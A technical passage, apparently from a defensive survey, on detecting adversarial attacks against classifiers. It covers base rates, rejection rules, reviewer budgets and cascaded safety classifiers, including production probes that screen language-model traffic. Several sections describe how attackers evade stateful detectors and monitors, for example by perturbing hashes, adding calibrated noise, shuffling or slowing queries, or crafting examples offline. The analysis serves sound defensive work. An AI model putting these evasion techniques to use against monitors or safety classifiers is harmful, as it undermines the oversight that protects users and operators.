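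Running a separate test for each customer and raising an alarm whenever any one sequence looks suspicious increases the risk of a false alarm, as Boström (2025) points out in *Testing Exchangeability for Multiple Sequences of P-values*. The simplest correction is to divide α by the number of sequences. For ten customers and an overall limit of 5%, each customer's test would need to reach a wealth of 200 before raising an alarm.

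Harmless changes break exchangeability just as attacks do. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing monitors of this kind detect only certain types of change or can't adapt as the data shift, and proposes a weighted version meant to do more. But an attacker might poison a monitor that adapts, just as they might poison a threshold recalibrated on recent inputs.

### Remembering earlier queries

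An attacker without a copy of the classifier can still build an adversarial example by sending it images and studying its answers. One common method starts from an image that already gets a wrong label and moves it in small steps towards the photograph the attacker wants misclassified, keeping each step that preserves the wrong label. This takes many nearly identical queries. In tests reported in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026), two such attacks each needed roughly 20,000 to 35,000 queries when no defence was in place.

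Stateful detectors look for these near-duplicates. Blacklight, a well-known example from 2022, works as follows.

1. Round the pixel values coarsely. In steps of 50, values of 110 and 114 both become 100, so a small alteration usually disappears.
2. Cut the rounded image into short segments and turn each into a hash, a code that is the same for identical segments.
3. Compare a sample of these codes with those stored from earlier queries, and flag the image if too many match.

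The stored codes come from all users, so spreading the queries over several accounts doesn't help the attacker.

Honest users send near-duplicates too. Lee, Fang and Chang tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of stills from fixed cameras. With its recommended ImageNet settings, it flagged 96 of them. Retuning it to stop these false alarms cut its detection of attack sequences from 100% to 41%.

Their own detector adds a second check, based on the probability the classifier gives to the original label. That probability tends to drift during an attack because each query depends on earlier answers, but they expect it to vary without a pattern in camera stills. Once at least 15 similar queries have accumulated, the detector runs a standard statistical test for correlation over time and raises an alarm only if it finds some. It flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 harmless ones.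 In a longer mixed stream, it identified attacks within about 45 queries on ImageNet, long before they could have succeeded. But a real camera can also produce a steady drift, for instance at dusk or as a car approaches, and 100 sequences of stills may not include many such cases.

### Attackers who avoid or outwit the memory

Blacklight does badly against attackers who take it into account. Lee, Fang and Chang evaded it by changing one randomly chosen value in each segment by a full rounding step, which alters nearly every code but only a small part of the picture. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes a randomised attack; Blacklight never detected it but caught nearly all the rival attacks.

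The newer detector resisted attack better than Blacklight in the one adaptive test its designers ran, which used OARS. OARS first probes a detector to find how much noise prevents a match, then adds that much to every query. On ImageNet, it succeeded against Blacklight on about half of the images with one attack and a third of them with another. It never succeeded against the newer detector's similarity check, which rounds more coarsely and adds secret randomness. This result is encouraging, but the test used only 20 images from each dataset.

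It also left the second check alone. As with VoteAlign, an attacker needs to defeat only one of the two checks. Many query attacks try a batch of random changes before choosing the next step, and the order within the batch doesn't matter. Shuffling the queries, or mixing in uninformative ones, might hide the drift. An attacker could also send queries slowly, since the detector saves memory by discarding groups of similar queries that haven't grown recently.

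The simplest way to evade a stateful detector is to prepare the adversarial example privately and send it once. The attacker can do this with a substitute model, or with a copy of the original if it is public. Training a good substitute takes computing power and data similar to the owner's, but an image that fools the substitute often fools the target as well. The target's log then contains a single query that resembles no earlier one, so the detector has nothing to match.

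A two-sample test can detect adversarial images made with networks other than the one it uses to compute features, if there are enough of them. USAD flagged every window of 50 such images. When only one image in 50 was adversarial, it flagged 5% of windows, the same as its false-alarm limit for windows with no attacks.

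## What one alarm means, and when to reject or escalate

When a detector flags an image, the owner has to decide what to do with it, and that depends on how likely the image is to be an attack. The TPR is the share of attacks that set off an alarm, but the owner needs the share of alarms that come from attacks. When attacks are rare, the second share can be much lower than the first.

### From error rates to the probability of an attack

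VoteAlign, the detector by Wan and Yang, flagged 99.97% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it and 0.027% of ordinary images. Suppose it screens ten million images, and one in 100,000 is an attack. It would flag practically all of the 100 attacks, but also about 2,700 ordinary images. Only about 100 of the 2,800 flagged images, or 3.6%, would be attacks.

Bayes' rule gives this probability for any base rate π:

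P(attack | alarm) = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Adaptive attacks make an alarm much less reliable. The verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far flagged 42.8% of successful PGD attacks designed to evade it, along with 5.55% of ordinary images. Even if one image in 1,000 were such an attack, a million images would produce 428 true alarms and about 55,400 false ones, so under 0.8% of alarms would be true. At the threshold with an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 38.8%, the share is almost the same.

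Builders of intrusion detectors have known about this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a small network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. With a perfect TPR and an FPR of one in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be real. Cutting the TPR to 70% would lower that share only to 58%, but raising the FPR tenfold instead would lower it to 17%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such a system, and expected staff to start ignoring alarms if most were false.

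Published tests often hide the problem because their test sets contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has diverted from the user's task. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. One detector they tested themselves had an AUC of 87.9%, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alarms were real. With the same error rates, about 80% of its alarms would have been real if half the sessions had been attacks.

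The odds of an attack after an alarm are the odds beforehand multiplied by TPR/FPR, the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is about 3,700 for VoteAlign and 7.7 for the verifier. The table shows the share of alarms that would be real.

| Base rate | VoteAlign, attacks that ignore it | Verifier, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 97% | 7.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 79% | 0.77% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27% | 0.08% |
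| 1 in 100,000 | 3.6% | 0.008% |

(The columns don't show which detector is better, since only the verifier faced attacks designed to evade it.)

The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the base rate, so designers can report it without knowing how common attacks are in anyone's traffic. They should give one ratio for each attack they tried, preferably with a table like this one. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) also recommends using a range of base rates, because owners rarely know the true one. It adds that an owner can raise the effective base rate by checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, where attacks are more common.

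### Why a p-value can't replace the base rate

Because a p-value is calculated from ordinary inputs alone, it doesn't measure how common attacks are or how they score. Suppose a detector flags every input with a p-value of 0.01 or less, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. If 90% of attacks score at or below that cut-off, 8.3% of the alarms are real. If attackers have learned to make their inputs score like ordinary ones, so that only 1% of attacks fall at or below the same cut-off, 0.1% of the alarms are real. An alarm then provides no evidence of an attack, because 0.1% of all inputs are attacks anyway.

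A very strict cut-off helps, but interpreting an alarm still requires a base rate. AdvScan, the power-monitoring detector described earlier, uses a cut-off of 0.00001. If it caught every attack and one input in a million was an attack, about 9% of its alarms would be real.

The attacker partly controls the two missing numbers. An attacker may send nothing for months and then a thousand images in an hour, so a yearly average attack rate describes neither period. The attacker also influences the TPR by choosing the attack. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive attacks described earlier cut the TPR of classifier confidence and energy to at most 0.6% at an FPR of 5%. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.1, so an alarm would lower the probability that the input is an attack.

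Counting alarms doesn't reveal the base rate of attacks either. One attack per 1,000 images would raise the share of images that the verifier flags from 5.55% to 5.59%. Its false positive rate varied far more than that between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

The verifier accepting an image is weak evidence too that the image is clean. If one in 1,000 images is an attack, acceptance lowers the chance that an image is an attack from 0.1% to 0.06%. The owner can be 99.94% sure that an accepted image is not an attack, but nearly all of that confidence comes from attacks being rare.

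### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If the detector catches 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Against the verifier, which has a bypass rate of 57%, the chance that at least one of three gets through would be 92%.

Real attempts aren't independent. Many may fail for the same reason, which helps the owner, but an attacker who sees the verdicts can learn from them. An attacker with a copy of the detector can test images in private and send only the one that works.

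Alarms need to have consequences when attackers have to test their images on the live system. If the detector catches 99% of an attacker's attempts and the owner suspends each account after its third alarm, the attacker has a 3% chance of success per account. Making 100 attempts would then take 34 accounts, which may be expensive if each requires a phone number or a payment card.

The same rule can hurt honest customers. At VoteAlign's FPR, a customer who uploads 10,000 images has about a 50% chance of three or more false alarms, so the owner should count alarms over a limited period. If the limit is three alarms in 100 uploads, an honest customer has about a three-in-a-million chance of reaching it. At an FPR of 1%, that chance would be 8%. These calculations treat false alarms as independent, but a customer whose camera produces unusual pictures may get many in a row.

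*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for computer networks. Acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring signals makes the detection system useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals.

### Chow's rule

Chow's 1970 rule is that a classifier should reject an input, meaning withhold its answer, when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of rejecting. If an error costs 1, rejecting costs c and the most likely class has probability p, then answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer only if p is above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, p has to be above 80%. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification (2020)* points out, the decision is the same whether p is 88% or 96%. The cost of rejecting can also vary between inputs, as in the version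 in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection (2023)*.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown (2018)* calls impossible in practice. An attacker can make them badly wrong. The classifier gave the altered panda image a 99.3% probability of being a gibbon, so the rule would have released that answer unless a rejection cost less than 0.7% as much as an error.

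*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between rejecting an input because it is ambiguous and rejecting it because it is unlike the training data, and puts adversarial examples in the second group. An owner worried about attacks should therefore calculate the probability of an attack from the detector's error rates and a base rate, then apply Chow's rule to that probability instead of relying on the classifier's confidence.

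### Choosing between three actions

Most owners can also escalate. Imagine a marketplace that screens product photographs for banned goods. An attack that gets through costs $1,000. A reviewer costs $2 per photograph and misses one attack in ten. Turning away an honest seller costs $50. (To keep the example short, ordinary classification mistakes cost nothing.) If q is the probability that a photograph is an attack, the expected costs are:

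- release: 1,000q
- escalate: 2 + 100q
- reject: 50(1 − q)

Releasing the input minimizes expected loss when q is below 0.22%, escalating does so between 0.22% and 32%, and rejecting does so above 32%. The right response to an alarm therefore depends on both the detector and the base rate.

| Detector and base rate | Probability of attack after an alarm | Release | Escalate | Reject | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
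| VoteAlign, 1 in 1,000 | 79% | $787 | $81 | $11 | Reject |
| VoteAlign, 1 in 100,000 | 3.6% | $36 | $5.57 | $48 | Escalate |
| Verifier, 1 in 1,000 | 0.77% | $7.66 | $2.77 | $50 | Escalate |
| Verifier, 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | $0.77 | $2.08 | $50 | Release |

In the last row, the best response to an alarm is to ignore it. The detector isn't worth running in that case, because its alarms wouldn't change what the owner does.

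An owner who can't estimate the base rate can instead calculate the lowest rate at which an alarm is worth reviewing. With these costs, that minimum is about one attack in 3,500 photographs for the verifier and one in 1.7 million for VoteAlign. It is usually easier to judge whether attacks are more common than one in 3,500 than to estimate their exact rate. But VoteAlign's minimum assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector. If an adaptive attack cut VoteAlign's TPR to 10%, the minimum would rise to about one in 170,000, and nine attacks in ten would get through without an alarm.

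### Limiting the error rate instead of setting costs

Sometimes nobody can sensibly quantify the harm of a rejection. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. In the paper's method, the owner instead chooses a maximum error rate for the inputs the system answers. The system then answers as many inputs as it can within that limit and rejects the rest. The share it answers is its *coverage*.

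The method needs a trained classifier, m labelled images and a tolerance δ for the chance of exceeding the limit.

1. Sort the images by the classifier's confidence, which is its largest softmax probability.
2. Try a threshold near the middle. Count the n images at or above it, and the e images among them that the classifier gets wrong.
3. Find the upper limit b on the true error rate by solving Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k, summed from j = 0 to e.
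4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, so that the system answers more inputs. Otherwise, try a higher one. Carry out k trials in all, where k is log₂ m rounded up.

The sum in step 3 is the probability of e or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. At any higher rate, so few errors would be even less likely. For a single threshold with δ = 0.1%, 10 errors in 1,000 answers give a limit of 2.4%, while 100 errors in 10,000 answers give 1.3%. Dividing δ by k corrects for trying k thresholds, any of which could have few errors by chance.

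Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on ImageNet with a limit of 2% and δ = 0.1%. They counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the classifier's top five. ResNet-50 answered 59.4% of new photographs and got 1.9% of those wrong, while an older network, VGG-16, answered 53.5%. When only the top class counted, ResNet-50 answered only 25.9%.

This guarantee assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the labelled images, so it no longer holds under attack. An attacker can also easily raise the classifier's confidence. In the feature-squeezing tests described earlier, the classifier was more confident about attacked photographs than about ordinary ones. If one input in 100 were a confident attack, the error rate among ResNet-50's answers could rise from 2% to about 3.6%. Adding attacked images to the labelled set would extend the guarantee only to the same kinds of attack,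 arriving in the same proportion.

### Why rejecting a slightly altered image can be costly

Tramèr's measure, robust accuracy with detection, counts rejecting any altered image as a success. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that rejection can cause problems of its own. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, a person may have to take over, even though the sign is still readable.

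Chen and colleagues show that a detector can score well on the usual measure, robust accuracy with detection, and still reject inputs with tiny changes. On MNIST digits, an earlier method called CCAT scored 75.5% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 and rejected only 1.8% of unaltered digits. But for 99.3% of the digits, it rejected some alteration no larger than 0.02. An attacker who only wanted to block service could therefore do so on nearly any digit.

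They propose that the cost of a rejection should fall as the alteration grows. A small change leaves the object easy to recognise, so the system ought to label it correctly. A large change may make a correct answer impossible, in which case rejecting is the best it can do. One of their formulas sets the cost of rejecting at

(1 − r/ε)ᵗ

where r is the size of the alteration, ε is the perturbation budget and t controls how quickly the cost falls. An error costs 1. With ε = 0.4 and t = 1, rejecting an alteration of 0.02 costs 0.95, and rejecting one of 0.3 costs 0.25. The system's loss on each image is the worst that an attacker could cause within the budget, through either a wrong label or a rejection. This is a way of comparing systems before deployment. At runtime, the owner doesn't have the original image and can't measure r.

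Chen and colleagues also prove how much more robust the classifier has to be if the system may not reject slightly altered images. Their proof covers two classes and a system that rejects every input close to the boundary. If the system may reject any image altered by up to ε, robustness at ε/2 is enough, the same factor of two as in Tramèr's theorem. If it has to correctly label every image altered by up to ε/2 and may reject only those altered more, the classifier has to be robust at ¾ε. For a budget of 8/255, the classifier then has to be robust at 6/255 instead of 4/255.

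### Fallbacks and provoked rejections

Zhang and colleagues argue that owners can tolerate some false alarms because a rejected input goes to a fallback, such as human review, a second proof of identity or a safe stop. How well this works depends on whom a rejection harms, because an attacker can deliberately trigger rejections.

The second proof of identity is the most resistant to this. An attacker who triggers an alarm at the gate has to enter a code, so the inconvenience falls mainly on the attacker. The code doesn't depend on the image, so altering the image doesn't help. Ho and colleagues describe a similar check, in which the recipient stopped a fraudster impersonating a Ferrari executive by asking a question based on knowledge they shared with the real executive.

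Faint alterations are less likely to fool human reviewers than the classifier, but all customers share the same reviewers. If the reviewers can handle 500 photographs a day, an attacker who uploads 10,000 crude adversarial examples creates 20 days of work. The owner must then delay honest sellers or release photographs unchecked, and releasing them may let through the attack that the crude examples were meant to hide. Limiting how many reviews each account can use would reduce the damage. Reviewers should also choose the correct label themselves instead of judging whether someone has altered the photograph, since they often can't see the alteration.

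A safe stop is the easiest fallback to abuse, because triggering one takes the attacker almost no effort or money and the harm falls on other people. One altered sign at a busy junction could stop every car that relies on the same detector, and stopping in fast traffic is itself dangerous. Zhang and colleagues say that a car can handle cautious refusals by stopping safely, which seems optimistic when anyone can put a sticker on a sign. Attackers would gain less if the car could first slow down and check a map or another sensor.

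The fallback also has to start in time. Ho and colleagues measure the time between the intervention and the moment when the victim can complete the action the attacker wants. A correct alarm doesn't prevent the harm if a reviewer removes a photograph after a buyer has paid for the banned goods.

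## What detection costs, and how staged checks reduce it

Even when nobody attacks, a detector delays every input and uses computing time. The system also refuses or further delays some ordinary inputs, reviewers spend time on alarms, and the owner has to collect calibration images. Reducing one of these burdens often increases another, so it helps to know roughly how large each one is.

### Running times

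The detectors that add the least computation reuse values the classifier already computes. VoteAlign scores features from the same CLIP pass that classifies the image, and Wan and Yang found that this added 2.62 ms per image on an RTX A6000 GPU. VoteAlign took 27% less time than CSR and 38% less than TTP, which both also encode an edited copy of the image.

The verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far is a second network, so each image needs a second forward pass (one run through a network). This roughly doubles the computation because the verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. They report 0.36 ms per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 ms on STL-10, but don't name the hardware. These times are shorter than VoteAlign's, probably because the images are much smaller. The images in Wan and Yang's tests have 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image.

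Detectors that search around each image take far longer. The table includes the two that Zhang and colleagues designed for standard networks, along with randomised smoothing. They timed all three on the same V100, an older GPU. The last column gives the time one GPU would need for a million images.

| Detector | Images | GPU | Time per image | A million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | CIFAR-10 | Not named | 0.36 ms | 6 minutes |
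| VoteAlign (added time) | ImageNet | RTX A6000 | 2.62 ms | 44 minutes |
| Search detector | ImageNet | V100 | 190 ms | 53 hours |
| Centroid detector | ImageNet | V100 | 421 ms | 117 hours |
| Randomised smoothing, 576 copies | ImageNet | V100 | 3,757 ms | 1,044 hours |

Zhang and colleagues' detectors are therefore 9 to 20 times faster than smoothing, mostly because they need fewer passes through the model. A gradient step takes about as much compute as two or three forward passes, so the ten-step search is equivalent to 20 to 30 forward passes, whereas smoothing ran 576, one for each noisy copy it classified.

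The comparison favors the faster detectors, though, because it doesn't account for the certificate that only smoothing gives each image. The noisy copies are also independent of one another, so a GPU with enough memory can process many of them at once, while gradient steps must run in sequence.

Even the search detector may be too slow for a car. It takes 190 ms on a V100, and Zhang and colleagues say a car's perception system has tens of milliseconds available, while content moderation has hundreds. Smoothing with the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used would take about eleven minutes per image at the measured speed.

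The fully certified detector needs almost no extra computing time, because it only compares the two highest scores that SortNet has already produced. Its main drawback is that it rejects a large share of ordinary images.

Some detectors also need a lot of memory. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) calculates that detectors built on large pretrained models add between 3.21 and more than 200 times the classifier's own number of parameters, with the highest ratios for small classifiers. Detectors that compare each input with stored reference images need more memory as the collection grows. Storing 1,024 feature values for each of 50,000 images takes about 200 megabytes. If the detector also records how every pair of images is related, it must store another 2.5 billion entries.

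Calibration also uses up data, since images used to set thresholds can't also train the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far held back 30% of their training images, half to choose the best version of the verifier and half to set its thresholds. An owner who already has a trained classifier can collect new images instead. VoteAlign's rule doesn't need these images to be labelled, but someone has to make sure that they contain no attacks, and the work recurs whenever the traffic or the classifier changes. Training data may be easier to reduce, as Wan and Yang found little improvement beyond 4,000 pairs of ordinary and attacked images.

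### The arithmetic of two stages

An owner who can't afford a slow check on every input can put a cheap one in front of it. This arrangement is called a cascade. Suppose the first stage costs c₁ per input and escalates a share e of inputs to a second stage that costs c₂. The average cost per input is

c₁ + e·c₂

Running the second stage on everything would cost c₂, so the cascade is cheaper whenever e is below 1 − c₁/c₂.

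In the simplest version, the system raises an alarm only if both stages flag the input. Its TPR is therefore the first stage's TPR multiplied by the second stage's TPR on the attacks the first stage flagged. If the first stage catches 90% of attacks, the whole system can't catch more than 90%, however good the second stage is.

The system's FPR is also the product of the two stages' rates, so the first stage's can be high. If the first stage flags 10% of ordinary inputs and the second flags 1% of those, the system refuses 0.1% of ordinary inputs. A false alarm at the first stage triggers one run of the second, which the user usually doesn't notice. The owner can therefore set the first threshold low enough to catch nearly all attacks. When attacks are rare, e is almost equal to the first stage's FPR, so the extra computation from a lower threshold is easy to calculate.

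*Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example from automated searches for software flaws in which 5% of the reported findings are real. The first stage flags 90% of real flaws and 30% of false ones, and the second flags 85% and 10% of those it receives. Out of 1,000 findings, the first stage passes on 330, of which 45 are real. The second stage leaves 67, of which 38 are real, so the share of real findings rises from 14% to 57%. The second stage also discards seven real flaws, which lowers the detection rate from 90% to 76.5%.

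This calculation assumes that the two stages make mistakes independently. *Agentic Security* warns that two differently worded prompts to the same language model tend to fail on the same cases. In the worst case, the second stage repeats every mistake of the first and adds only delay. Image classifiers also share many mistakes. An attacker who knows the design needs to evade only the first stage.

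A cascade lowers the average delay but not the longest one. If the first stage is as fast as VoteAlign, the second is as slow as the centroid detector, and 5% of images are escalated, the average delay is about 24 ms. Checking an escalated image still takes about 424 ms, which matters for a car that has to react to each sign in time. An attacker can also raise the share of images escalated by sending many inputs that trigger the first stage, so the second stage needs spare capacity.

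*AMDS* (2026), a defence for network intrusion detectors, extends this approach to three stages. It computes the Mahalanobis distance only for highly suspicious traffic, because the computation required grows with the square of the number of features. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) proposes a first stage that needs almost no extra computation. It tracks how uncertain a language model is about each successive word of a prompt, which the model computes anyway. The system calls a separate safety classifier only if this uncertainty changes suspiciously. With c₁ near zero, the share of calls saved is the share of prompts that score below the threshold.

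### A cascade in production

The best-documented deployment screens text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic checks conversations with its language models for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Unlike the detection of altered images, this task has no original input, correct label or perturbation budget, because the harm lies in what the text means, and an attacker can reword a request freely. An expert can also judge a flagged exchange (the user's message and the model's answer) by reading it, whereas an altered photograph may look ordinary. We can therefore infer little about image detectors from the detection rates, but the costs are calculated the same way.

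In Anthropic's first cascade, a small language model checked every exchange and escalated about 10% of them to a model roughly three times as expensive. If the larger model costs 1 per exchange, the formula gives an average cost of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that, or 77%, which is the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

The formula also implies that the cascade should use 2.3 times less compute than running the larger model on everything. The reported saving over the earlier single classifier was 5.4 times, but a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the predicted 2.3.

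The first stage accounted for 77% of the computation, so escalating less could save at most the remaining 23%. To make the first stage lighter, Anthropic replaced its small model with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that the protected model already produces while writing its answer. VoteAlign saves computation in the same way by reusing CLIP's features. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of one). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

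In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The second stage combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's, weighted 0.55 and 0.45. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives a total of about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues also report a roughly eightfold reduction. They found that the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, which may be why combining the probe and classifier worked well.

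| System | Computation, relative to the previous generation | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (separate checks on the message and the answer) | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| First cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the computation used by the previous safeguard, not by the language model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new safeguard adds about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. This roughly agrees with the 3.5% figure, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

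Out of every 10,000 exchanges, the probe escalates about 550 and the system refuses about five. If the probe alone had refused exchanges at that threshold, users would have seen about 110 times as many refusals. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it reported for the first generation in 2025. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. The first cascade refused a slightly smaller share of exchanges than the final system does.

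Anthropic has since made false alarms less disruptive in another way. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer flagged queries on some topics. The safeguards were deliberately cautious and triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. Anthropic later explained that starting with a very broad biology classifier had let it release the model while research on a more precise classifier continued. An image service could similarly send flagged photographs to a robust classifier, so that a false alarm would result in a somewhat less reliable label instead of no label.

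### When escalation helps and when it doesn't

A cascade can also let the first stage decide the clear cases in both directions. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this design at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe accepts requests that score below one threshold and flags those that score above another, and only the requests in between go to a language model. Kramár and colleagues cite an earlier cascade from a 2001 paper by Viola and Jones, a face detector that used simple tests to discard most of a picture before applying slower ones.

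The error rate was lowest when the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified about 8% of requests. Escalating more requests to it raised the error rate, presumably because its wrong verdicts replaced some correct ones from the probe. The error rate was a weighted average that counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, and the error bars were wide.

Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade beat the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. If the probe costs almost nothing, that means escalating about 2% of requests; escalating 8% would bring the cost to about a twelfth. The two results may come from different settings, or the escalated requests may have been shorter than average. Because a few long inputs can cost more than many short ones, an owner should measure e as a share of the second stage's workload.

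Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

A first stage that takes little compute is only useful if it ranks inputs well. *WebOverlay* (2026), which looks for pop-ups that cover web pages, tested several candidate first stages on 2,364 pages. One couldn't separate pages with these pop-ups from the rest at all. Another had to escalate almost every page to keep nearly all the true cases, and halving the second stage's work meant losing about a third of those cases. The paper recommends running the better model on every page and using the cascade only when the load is too high. Before building a cascade, a system's owner can run the same test by plotting the share of attacks the first stage escalates against the share of all traffic it escalates. The test should include some attacks designed to evade the first stage.

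### A budget for a million images a day

Suppose a service receives a million photographs a day, of which 100 are successful adaptive attacks. Its ten reviewers can each check 1,000 photographs a day. If every alarm goes to a reviewer, the detector can flag at most 1% of the photographs.

The table uses the verifier's detection rates for adaptive PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report a detection rate at an FPR of 0.1%, but it can't be higher than the rate at 1%.

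| FPR | False alarms per day | Reviewers needed | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 50 | 39 | 61 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10 | 22 | 78 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | at most 22 | at least 78 |

Lowering the FPR from 5% to 1% saves 40 reviewers but lets through 17 more attacks a day. The first ten reviewers check about 465 photographs for each attack they are shown, while the other 40 would check about 2,300. At the $2 per review assumed earlier, that is about $930 per attack for the first ten and $4,600 for the other 40, so the extra reviewers are worth hiring only if an attack does more than about $4,600 in damage.

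The owner should aim for an FPR a little below 1%, because the queue keeps growing if it receives more photographs than the reviewers can handle. With 10,000 calibration images, the Neyman–Pearson rule described earlier gives an average FPR of 0.84%, or 8,400 false alarms a day. This leaves the reviewers room for another 1,600 photographs on days when the detector flags more than usual.

The review budget would be quite different for other attackers. With the Carlini–Wagner-style attack described earlier, even 50 reviewers would see only about three attacks a day at an FPR of 5%. If the attackers ignored the detector, VoteAlign would raise about 270 false alarms a day, which one reviewer could handle. Tightening it would also add few misses, since it missed only one more of the 3,066 test attacks when Wan and Yang limited its measured FPR to 0.02%.

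An automatic second check could allow the service to run the verifier at 5% without hiring anyone. It would have to clear at least four fifths of the 50,000 false alarms while keeping more than 55% of the attacks the verifier flagged. If it kept fewer attacks, the owner would catch more by running the verifier alone at 1%. If it kept 90%, the reviewers would see 35 attacks a day instead of 22. An attacker who knew about both checks could make even 55% hard to reach.

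If the second check were as slow as the centroid detector, it would need about six GPU-hours a day for the 50,000 escalated photographs, or 117 for all one million. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, running it on every photograph would cost about $230 a day, while 10,000 reviews cost $20,000. This service would therefore gain little from using a fast first stage to decide which photographs get the better check. It could run both checks on every photograph and combine their scores, so that an attack with a low score on one could still raise an alarm. A cascade is more useful when the second stage is a large language model, or when the service can't tolerate the extra delay on every input.

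## Reporting detection rates with confidence intervals

The verifier's 38.8% detection rate, which the budget for a million photographs a day treated as exact, came from three training runs with 1,000 attacks each. Repeating the experiment could easily have given 35% or 43%. A confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved a measured rate. The right way to calculate it depends on whether chance affected the choice of test images, the threshold or the training.

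### A single rate

Suppose a detector makes k errors on n independent inputs, so the measured error rate is p = k/n. The textbook 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of interval for language-model tests with many questions. The interval works badly when errors are rare. With no errors, its width is zero, as if the rate were known perfectly. VoteAlign missed one of 3,066 attacks, and the formula puts its TPR between 99.90% and 100.03%.

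Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem with simulated tests. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions. In their title, they warn about tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, but the VoteAlign example shows that even thousands of inputs can be too few, because the number of errors has to be reasonably large.

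Two other intervals handle small counts properly. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from a lower limit L to an upper limit U. If the true rate were U, the chance of k or fewer errors would be 2.5%. If it were L, the chance of k or more would be 2.5%. Solving for the two limits gives

L = B(0.025; k, n − k + 1)

U = B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

where B(q; a, b) is the value that a Beta(a, b) distribution falls below with probability q. (L is 0 if there were no errors, and U is 1 if every input was an error.) The Wilson interval is

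(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) · √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4), with z = 1.96

VoteAlign raised 27 false alarms in 100,000 images. The 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate is 0.0178% to 0.0393% by the Clopper–Pearson method and 0.0186% to 0.0393% by the Wilson method. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than they need to be. A detector's owner who has promised a customer a maximum rate may still want Clopper–Pearson, because its intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The Python library SciPy computes both.

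If only one direction matters, the whole 5% can go on that side. Replacing 0.975 with 0.95 in the formula for U gives 0.0372% for the 27 false alarms, the limit Wan and Yang report.

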